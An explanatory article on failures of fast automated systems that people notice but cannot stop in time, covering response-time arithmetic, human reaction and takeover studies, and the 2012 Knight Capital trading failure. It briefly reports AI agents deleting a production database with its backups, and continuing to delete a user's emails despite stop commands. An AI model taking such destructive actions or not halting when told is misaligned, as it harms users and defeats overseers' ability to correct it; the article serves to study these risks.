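# Failures of fast automated systems that people see but cannot stop in time

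## When a failure moves faster than the people watching it

Automated systems trade shares, fly aircraft, run reactors and install software, and in most of these jobs a person watches the system and has some way to stop it. A human override is an action a person takes to stop, reverse or replace what an automated system is doing. Designers and regulators rely on it as a last defence when the automation goes wrong. Some failures do most of their damage in seconds or minutes, while the people watching are still working out what has happened, so an override comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

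The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in a 1959 lecture to American scientists. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people can act too slowly to control their machines effectively, much as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

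Failures of this kind have since occurred in several industries. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes, after an automated trade set off high-frequency trading programs (Defense One, 2015). In 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes. Airline crews have had to work out, in flight, what had gone wrong with the automation. Faulty software updates have spread worldwide before their makers could recall them. Operators of nuclear and chemical plants have long had to decide which stops can be left to a person and which must be automatic. The newest cases involve AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. One such agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.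 *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the 695 incidents it analyses.

### The response chain and the available time

Between a failure and its end lies a response chain. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and then wait for the action to take effect. The available time runs from the start of the failure until nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. An override succeeds only if

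time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < available time

If the response chain takes longer than the available time, there is a response-time mismatch, and the override fails however competent the people are.

Nuclear engineers use nearly the same inequality. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task in an emergency. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) defines detection as noticing cues or gathering information, understanding as fitting the pieces of information into a mental model that makes sense of the situation, decision-making as choosing a strategy or plan, and execution as carrying it out on a physical component or system.

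A later NRC edition of the method puts these steps on a timeline. The time required is the sum of their durations. Execution includes walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective gear. If several teams must cooperate, the time they need to coordinate also counts. The available time, which the NRC calls the system time window, ends when action no longer helps, for example because the reactor core is already damaged. Some of this time passes before the plant produces a cue and somebody acknowledges it, so operators have only the remainder to respond.

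The NRC's sum ends when the operators have finished acting. For fast failures, it should have a separate term for the time the system then takes to stop, because the damage continues until it does. A train keeps moving after the driver brakes, and a stop command has to reach every machine running the faulty program.

These durations vary, so Xing and colleagues treat both the time required and the time available as probability distributions. They calculate the chance that the operators get a step wrong, P_c, and the chance that time runs out, P_t. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). In an invented example where P_c is 10 per cent and P_t is 30 per cent, the operators fail 37 per cent of the time. They would still fail 30 per cent of the time if they never made a mistake.

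Operators need more than time and skill to stop a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, treats a person's approval as little more than a formality unless that person has good evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change the result. The time it takes to get that authority is easy to overlook when adding up the steps of a response. An operator who must telephone a superior for permission takes longer to decide than one who may act alone.

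### People in the loop and people on the loop

How serious this problem is depends on whether the system waits for a person. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and may intervene.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used "in the loop" for robots that apply force only on a human command, and "on the loop" for robots that can apply force without one but have an operator who can override them. It called a weapon "out of the loop" if it needs no human input. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applied the same division to automated systems in general, from thermostats to cars.

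The danger of a slow response depends on what the system does when the person does nothing. If the system needs approval, a slow reviewer delays the work but no damage occurs in the meantime, whereas a supervised system keeps running, so a fault continues until someone stops it. Scharre points out that a supervised system may therefore do great damage if it performs its tasks much faster than its operators can react. He gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where the steering wheel gives an inattentive occupant only an illusion of control. The wheel may still be useful in a slow car with an attentive driver.

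Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was on the loop but the supervision was very limited. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, quoted in Heller (2023), similarly counts a weapon as autonomous even if operators can override it, so long as it can select and engage targets without further input once activated.

People become less careful when they have to approve every action in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this control in the loop as the strongest and slowest kind, but warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions rises. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this happens with AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying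 close attention to what they approve. Once they have approved a harmful action, they have to stop it while it is under way, as a person on the loop would, and they may not know that there is anything to stop.

Requiring approval also makes an agent less useful, since the point of an agent is that it works alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even where effective oversight is possible, its cost can undermine that advantage. As a compromise, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring individual approval only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are affected, and relying on monitoring for the rest.

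### How harm depends on the response time

The override condition gives a yes or a no. Many failures have no single moment at which everything is lost, and the damage simply mounts until somebody stops it. Scharre calls the amount of damage a system could do before an operator can correct it its "damage potential", and makes it depend on the hazard of the task and on the time from failure to correction. Written as a formula, harm is the rate of damage summed over the time until the stop:

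H = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

Here r(t) is the rate of damage at time t, and T is the moment when the stop takes effect. The response chain determines T, while r(t) depends on the system and what it is connected to.

A faster response prevents more harm when the damage accelerates. Suppose a failure causes one unit of damage in its first minute, and the people in charge cut their response time from ten minutes to five. If the damage continues at one unit a minute, the total falls by half, from ten units to five. If the rate instead doubles every minute, the total after n minutes is 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the same improvement cuts the damage from 1,023 units to 31, a factor of 33.

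| Stop takes effect after | Total harm, constant rate | Total harm, rate doubling every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 31 |
| 9 minutes | 9 | 511 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 1,023 |

When each minute's loss is double that of the minute before, observers can easily wait too long. After five minutes they have seen only 3 per cent of what they will have lost by the tenth, and the tenth minute alone brings slightly more than half of the total. If they spend the second five minutes making sure that something is wrong, the other 97 per cent of the loss occurs in that time.

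The same arithmetic gives the available time once the bearable loss is known. An owner who can survive a loss of 100 units has 100 minutes at the constant rate and about six minutes and 40 seconds at the doubling rate. A reserve twice as large adds 100 minutes in the first case but roughly one minute in the second, so larger reserves are a poor defence against damage that compounds.

Real failures need not follow either curve. Some stop because nothing is left to destroy, and Scharre lists the amount of ammunition a weapon carries among the limits on its damage potential. If a deletion takes nine seconds, cutting the response time from ten minutes to five does not reduce the damage. Copies can increase the damage, because a software flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type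 operating at the same time.

### Unseen, misunderstood, or too fast to stop

When an accident happens under human supervision, the supervisors may have missed the failure, seen it without understanding it, or understood it but been unable to act in time. The NRC method requires analysts to treat these failures separately. An analyst examining a failure of understanding assumes that the operators detected the cues correctly, and one examining a failure of execution assumes that detection, diagnosis and decision all went well. The separation matters because a remedy for one step may not help with another.

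Wiener compared the failure nobody sees to ataxia. Patients with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet they cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, the power to change a machine's course is useless to people who don't know that they should. Wang and colleagues found that in 152 of their 695 incidents, errors went unnoticed until they had affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so that it admitted the users it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw. Tests, alarms and independent checks might have helped here, but a faster stop button would not have.

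Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, is an example of a failure that people saw but misunderstood. According to Scharre, ice disabled the airspeed indicators and the autopilot disengaged. Eleven seconds later, the pilots had correctly identified the loss of the indicators. The aircraft was flying normally and there was no emergency. The crew then misread their data, made a series of errors and stalled the aircraft. Scharre partly blames poor interfaces and opaque automation. An earlier alarm could have saved at most eleven seconds, and a switch to disconnect the autopilot would not have helped because the autopilot had already disconnected itself. The relevant remedies are clearer displays and better practice at diagnosis, but good automation gives operators fewer chances to practice. Mitchell and colleagues credit this point to the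 psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

The remaining failures are too fast to stop. Wang and colleagues classed 60 incidents as visible but without a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, and in 54 of them the agent was working with high autonomy. In another 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person did not work. The categories overlap, the counts come from publicly reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues decline to infer from them how common each failure is in use. Their twelve categories also don't include one for failures that people saw and misread, so the counts can't be used to tell which of the three situations is most frequent.

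A failure is too fast for people to stop if acting and waiting for the effect would take longer than the available time, even if they noticed, understood and decided at once. No extra vigilance or training, and no second person at the screen, could then have stopped it in time. The nine-second deletion comes close to meeting this condition.

A user watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software delete her email. She understood what was happening, but her stop commands did not halt the agent, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. A stop command that worked from her phone would probably have saved many of them.

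When even a perfect operator would react too late, the remaining options are to have an automatic rule stop the system, to slow the system down, to require approval before the dangerous step, or to keep the system's actions reversible. Each works only under certain conditions. An automatic rule needs a measurable sign that the failure has begun, so it cannot stop a failure that no instrument detects. Wang and colleagues observe that an action can be reversed only if it leaves intact whatever the reversal requires. If an agent deletes a database and its backups, the deletion cannot be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, will always be effective against AI agents.

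A late override may still be worth having. Scharre claims only that a human operator can help limit the damage from a failure, not necessarily prevent it. In the doubling example, a stop at nine minutes is too late for the owner with a reserve of 100 units, but it still prevents 512 units of harm that a stop at ten minutes would allow, and other people might have borne those losses.

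## How long people take to notice, understand and act

In the simplest test of reaction time, a person presses a button when a signal appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, 2015) gave this test to 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who clicked a mouse whenever a black-and-white target appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. Age added about half a millisecond per year. Woods and colleagues subtracted the time needed to start a finger movement and estimated that detecting the target took 131 milliseconds.

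This is close to the best that people can do. The participants had practised, had only one thing to do, and knew the next target would come within two seconds. They still missed about 3 per cent of the targets, if responses that took longer than a second count as misses.

### Choosing among several responses

People take longer when different signals call for different responses. The psychologist W. E. Hick measured this in 1952 with ten lamps and ten keys, one under each finger. Every five seconds a lamp lit up, and the participant pressed the matching key. Hick's law describes the result:

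time = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, and a and b are constants that depend on the task and the person. The logarithm measures the participant's uncertainty in bits, and the added 1 accounts for uncertainty about whether a signal will come. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) puts b at about 200 milliseconds per bit in Hick's experiment.

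Suppose an operator watches for one alarm and answers it in 0.23 seconds. If b is 0.2 seconds, a must be 0.03 seconds. The same operator would need 0.43 seconds with three possible alarms, 0.63 with seven and 0.83 with fifteen, which is only 0.6 seconds more than with one.

The delay is this short only if the operator already knows which response belongs to which alarm. Liu and colleagues limit the law to simple tasks with an uncertainty of roughly one to four bits, and criticise interface designers who apply it to searching a screen or weighing a decision. The law does not predict how long an operator needs to work out what an unfamiliar alarm means.

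### Surprise and startle

Real failures usually come without warning. In *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Thackray (1988) reviewed research on unexpected events. In one experiment, secretaries had to press a button near their typewriters when a buzzer sounded, which happened once or twice a week for six months. In the first month they typically took 0.8 seconds, about a third longer than when they knew the buzzer was coming. Drivers braking for an unexpected hazard were slower by a similar proportion. Across the studies Thackray compared, surprise added at most 22 to 35 per cent to response time.

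Startle is an involuntary reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a gunshot. Thackray asked people to move a control stick as soon as they heard any sound. They took 0.37 seconds on average after quiet tones but 0.89 seconds after an unexpected blast of noise. In a similar experiment with a pistol shot, the slowest person took 3.3 seconds. One of the slow responders said afterwards, "It took me a moment to realize what I had to do."

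Startle disrupts thinking for much longer than it delays the first movement. Thackray cites experiments in which a loud noise impaired people's mental arithmetic or symbol matching for 17 to 31 seconds. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* reports 30 to 60 seconds for tasks that involve processing information. A startled operator may therefore press a familiar button within a second or so and still struggle to diagnose the fault half a minute later.

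Most of these experiments used simple laboratory tasks, but *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 professional pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning, while listening to numbers and clicking once for odd and twice for even. The more startled the pilots said they had been, the more slowly they answered. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between surprise and response speed. The pilots flew alone and rated their own reactions, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full crew, but its result is consistent with the older finding that startle slows thinking.

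### Taking back control from an automated car

Research on automated driving measures several steps of a person's response together. The cars drive themselves under certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, the car drives at 100 km/h on a motorway while the participant does a memory task. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car signals the participant to take over, seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Researchers call those seven seconds the time budget.

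Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. They counted takeover time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the studies' 520 average times, one for each group and condition, was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

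Takeover times vary partly because drivers choose to take longer when they can. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had little reason to hurry. Takeovers averaged 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when a collision was close. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover is sometimes safer than a fast one.

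How quickly drivers take over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. In experiments that compared the two directly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to movement, because drivers may need longer to get their hands back to the wheel than to perceive and process the request. Drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer, but that figure comes from only a few studies.

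After first touching the wheel or pedals, drivers still need time to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The total, about seven seconds, equals the entire time budget in the Delft experiment. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) found that in more urgent situations drivers reacted sooner but handled the car more roughly and took longer to complete the whole takeover.

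Cars on the road may give far less notice than seven seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations where the automation failed to stay in lane. One vehicle left its lane 0.56 seconds after asking the driver to take over, and the other after 0.47 seconds. A driver who had relied on the request almost certainly could not respond in that time, although a person waiting with a finger on a button could.

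### Why the slowest responders matter most

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover times and found that most drivers typically respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer than the average. A car maker that allowed drivers only the average takeover time would therefore leave many of them too little time.

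As an invented example, suppose that individual drivers' takeover times average 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data.

| Time budget | Drivers who would respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the mean) | 40 per cent |
| 7 seconds | 1.6 per cent |
| 11.3 seconds | 0.1 per cent |

Giving drivers seven seconds to take over, more than twice the mean takeover time, would still leave 16,000 too slow in every million takeovers. Reducing the failures to one in a thousand would take about four more seconds. The mean is a poor guide to these slow responses, and an accident may come from a driver who is asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate crash rates or set a safe time budget.

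The experiments probably understate how slow the slowest people are. Participants who never responded are missing from the reported averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Participants also expected a request to take over, and in the Delft experiment they waited at most a minute for it. But simulated danger may give people less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers.

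Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They don't recommend giving everyone a very long warning, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Adjusting the warning to the driver also requires the car to foresee the problem. If a sensor fails suddenly just before a bend, the car can't give a slow driver extra time.

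### Why watching is harder than doing

Most people who supervise automation wait far longer than a minute for something to go wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the long wait makes the job close to impossible. She cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Bainbridge added that making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

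An audible alarm can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Automation can also hide a fault. If a valve leaks, a controller may compensate by pumping harder, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer keep up. When the operator sees a change, much of the time available to respond has gone.

Bainbridge's larger argument is that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, including the rare and difficult cases, while the operators lose the practice they need to handle them. A skilled operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but after months of watching may overshoot, correct too far, and be unable to tell whether the readings reflect a fault or their own clumsy control. An emergency requires more skill than normal running because it calls for unusual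 actions. Bainbridge wrote that managers at one plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Operators who are not controlling a system also know less about what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge, and any quick decision they make must rest on very little information.

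Computers are often put in charge because they decide faster and take more factors into account than people can. Bainbridge concluded that a person cannot check such decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She argues mainly from industrial experience and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. The takeover experiments don't measure this either, since a minute of automated driving is too short for attention or skill to fade.

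### How much training and better alarms help

The main reply to Bainbridge is that designers can help people notice, understand and act faster through practice, clearer displays and better alarms. Several of these improvements have shortened response times enough to matter in a car.

| Measure | Time saved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s | Zhang and colleagues |
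| No device in the driver's hand | 0.56 s | Zhang and colleagues (model estimate) |
| Takeover request with a sound | 0.51 s | Zhang and colleagues (model estimate) |
| Vibration added to the sound | 0.35 s | Zhang and colleagues (model estimate) |
| Second loud noise instead of the first | 0.48 s | Thackray |
| Two months of practice at choosing among 15 signals | 0.20 s | Calculated from slopes in Liu and colleagues |

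The model estimates start from an urgent takeover of 2.15 seconds, so half a second is a substantial share of that time. A few studies that compared sound or vibration with a purely visual request found a larger gain, about 1.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless expect little from further types of alert and recommend preparing and training drivers instead. Practice also has benefits that are harder to time. Simulator research found that methods for managing startle and surprise can improve pilots' decisions, according to Halldale's *First Look*, an article on airline crew training.

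It is less clear how long the gains last. The second loud noise came within about 15 minutes of the first, and drivers repeated the takeover in the same session or the next, but a supervisor may face a real failure years after the last exercise. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control or simulator practice, but pointed out that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

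*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the usual remedies of training, procedures and better design often aim to make people's performance less variable, yet few of them would work if people did not adapt to circumstances. For example, an operator following a written procedure still has to notice when it does not fit the fault.

Even lasting improvements would not make people fast enough for every failure. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she required a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

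### Delays inside organisations

Unlike the driver of a car, the person who sees an alarm in a company or a power plant may have to call someone else before acting. Bainbridge observed that when a junior operator watches the system and calls a supervisor if something looks wrong, the supervisor will also be unable to take over without recent practice and up-to-date knowledge. If the supervisor needs as long to get a feel for the process as the manual operators Bainbridge described, the call delays any well-informed decision by 15 to 30 minutes.

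In a hypothetical case with plausible delays, a company's alert system automatically pages an engineer at night. The engineer is asleep, so the system pages a colleague ten minutes later. The colleague answers after five minutes, spends ten minutes logging in and reading the data, and needs another five to reach a manager with the authority to shut the service down. Half an hour has passed before anyone acts. If the manager is on a flight and nobody else has that authority, the delay grows to hours.

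Assembling a team makes slow responses more likely, because the team has to wait for its last member. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of joining a call within ten minutes, independently of the others. If the decision needs four people, the chance that all of them have joined by then is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. With eight people it is 43 per cent. Each additional specialist may improve the diagnosis, but also makes a late start more likely.

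In this example, faster reactions would save a second or two out of thirty minutes. The company would save far more by letting the engineer on duty stop the service without permission. It would have to accept some unnecessary shutdowns, and it would still need to make sure somebody answers the page.

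## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty trading program that ran for 45 minutes

Knight Capital's trading software failed on the morning of 1 August 2012, and although staff were at work, they took about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for its customers and for itself, and it accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such firms, investigated the failure and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

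### How 212 orders became four million trades

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent one or more "child" orders to fill each one.

SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, so that Power Peg would stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which disabled it for Power Peg. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, so it didn't discover that the function would now keep sending child orders after the parent was complete.

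In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new New York Stock Exchange system for trading small investors' orders. Firms had little time to prepare. According to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the exchange got approval for the program only a month before its 1 August launch, and had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

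Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, a simple form of staged rollout. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The staged rollout did not expose the mistake, probably because the flagged orders only began to arrive on 1 August. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which its author describes as a second- or third-hand account, adds that Knight tested the new function on one live server beforehand. The test succeeded because that server had the new code.

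When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

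Each of the 212 small retail orders led on average to about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares. An execution averaged about 100 shares, so a check on individual trades would have flagged little. Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best available quote, but it did not limit how many orders SMARS sent. It also did not apply to orders that customers had placed before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 of these.

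### The signs people had

The first sign came at 8:01, about an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Other flagged orders, intended for trading before the open, had triggered the e-mails. By 9:30, a group of employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem later that morning.

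It is unclear how much a reader could have learned from these e-mails at the time, though they look damning in retrospect. The engineer John Allspaw asks in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) whether Knight's systems had sent such messages before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough information to act on. The SEC did not answer these questions in its findings. An engineer might reasonably have been reassured to read that a function nobody had used for nine years was "disabled".

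After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. *Nanex: Speed Kills* (2012) quotes the data company Nanex as saying that its alarms went off for hundreds of stock symbols and that several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell.

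People therefore noticed the failure within minutes, and most of the 45 minutes must have gone to the later steps of the response.

### Why the staff did not disconnect SMARS

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had taken place. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display account limits, so a person had to know an account's limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and on 1 August its reports were inaccurate.

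The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so the staff could see that something was wrong but could not quickly tell which program was causing it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, engineers first suspected the firm's trading algorithms and switched off the new and experimental ones. They worked out only later, from the logs, that the algorithms were sending correct orders and SMARS was filling them many times over.

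Meanwhile SMARS kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault in a live market. Knight had not told its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that the delay bewildered traders at other firms, because executives in the business typically have a simple command that halts trading at once.

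Knight may also have had a kill switch, a command that disconnects a whole system at once. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the firm used one at 10:15. The account is unreliable in places. It gives Knight ten SMARS servers instead of eight and overstates the size of the positions by a billion dollars. If it is right about the switch, Knight could have stopped the trading much earlier but took a long time to decide to do so.

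### A rollback that spread the fault

In one attempt to fix the problem, the technicians removed the new code, which they suspected and which was only days old, from the seven servers that had it. But the old code contained the defective Power Peg function, and orders were still arriving with the flag that switched it on, so all eight servers could now run it. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them.

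Allspaw defends the decision, asking whether anyone would be surprised that engineers who see a problem just after releasing new code go back to the last version that worked. He also objects to judging their choice by the size of the loss, which they could not have known in advance.

His defence is fair about the diagnosis, since Power Peg had sat unused on those servers for years without causing trouble. But the rollback could help only if the new code was at fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, and the technicians could then have looked for the fault without losing more money.

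### How soon a position limit would have stopped the trading

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position, which adds long and short positions together rather than netting them. But Knight did not connect this limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. A connected limit would have been a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit.

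The gross position grew to $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. If someone had stopped the trading after five minutes, the position would already have been about $740 million, some 370 times the limit.

We can estimate the losses by assuming that Knight would always have lost about 7 per cent of its position, the share it actually lost.

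| Trading stops after | Gross position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 2 minutes | $296 million | $20 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures are averages, and the real rate was uneven. A *New York Times* analysis cited by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. These totals include other firms' trades, but they suggest that Knight's positions grew more slowly at first than the average implies. The rise also fits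 a rollback that made matters worse partway through, although the SEC did not say when it happened.

The comparison would hold even if the positions had grown at only a tenth of the average rate for the first five minutes. The account would still have reached $2 million after about eight seconds, and a person who stopped the trading after five minutes would have been left with $74 million in positions.

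The limit would have worked this well only with up-to-date figures. A circuit breaker that took its data from PMON would have been late whenever PMON was. Knight's existing position limits also did not count orders the firm had sent but that had not yet traded, and some of those could still have traded after the block.

A limit of $2 million might also have been too strict. The 33 Account held several kinds of positions, and on a busy day it might have passed the limit even though nothing was wrong. Blocking all orders would then have been a false trip, an unnecessary automatic stop that interrupts customers' trading. Knight could have set a far higher limit and still kept the loss manageable. At the average rate, the position would have reached $100 million in about 41 seconds, with an estimated loss of $7 million. Knight had absorbed a loss of nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when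 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes.

The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, a control that would not have required Knight to set a dollar limit. If a customer wants 500 shares and SMARS has already bought 500, any further purchase for that order is a mistake. This check could have blocked the excess trades from the first completed order onwards, and a busy day would have been unlikely to trigger it.

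### What the market access rule required

US law already required controls of this kind. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its first provisions from July 2011. The rule covers broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the market access rule, the SEC considered controls inadequate if they did not apply before orders reached the market. It gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

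The text of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a firm to have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a preset credit or capital threshold
- reject erroneous orders, including those of an unsuitable price or size and those that appear to be duplicates

The firm must also describe its controls in writing and review them regularly. Once a year its chief executive must certify that they comply.

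According to the SEC, Knight failed on all of these counts. It had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders, and nothing in SMARS to catch duplicates. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch an error that SMARS introduced. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice.

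Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect, and the participants concluded that the controls were sufficient. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After the test-data incident in October 2011, Knight again made changes to prevent that particular error but did not consider whether another system could send bad orders.

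Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

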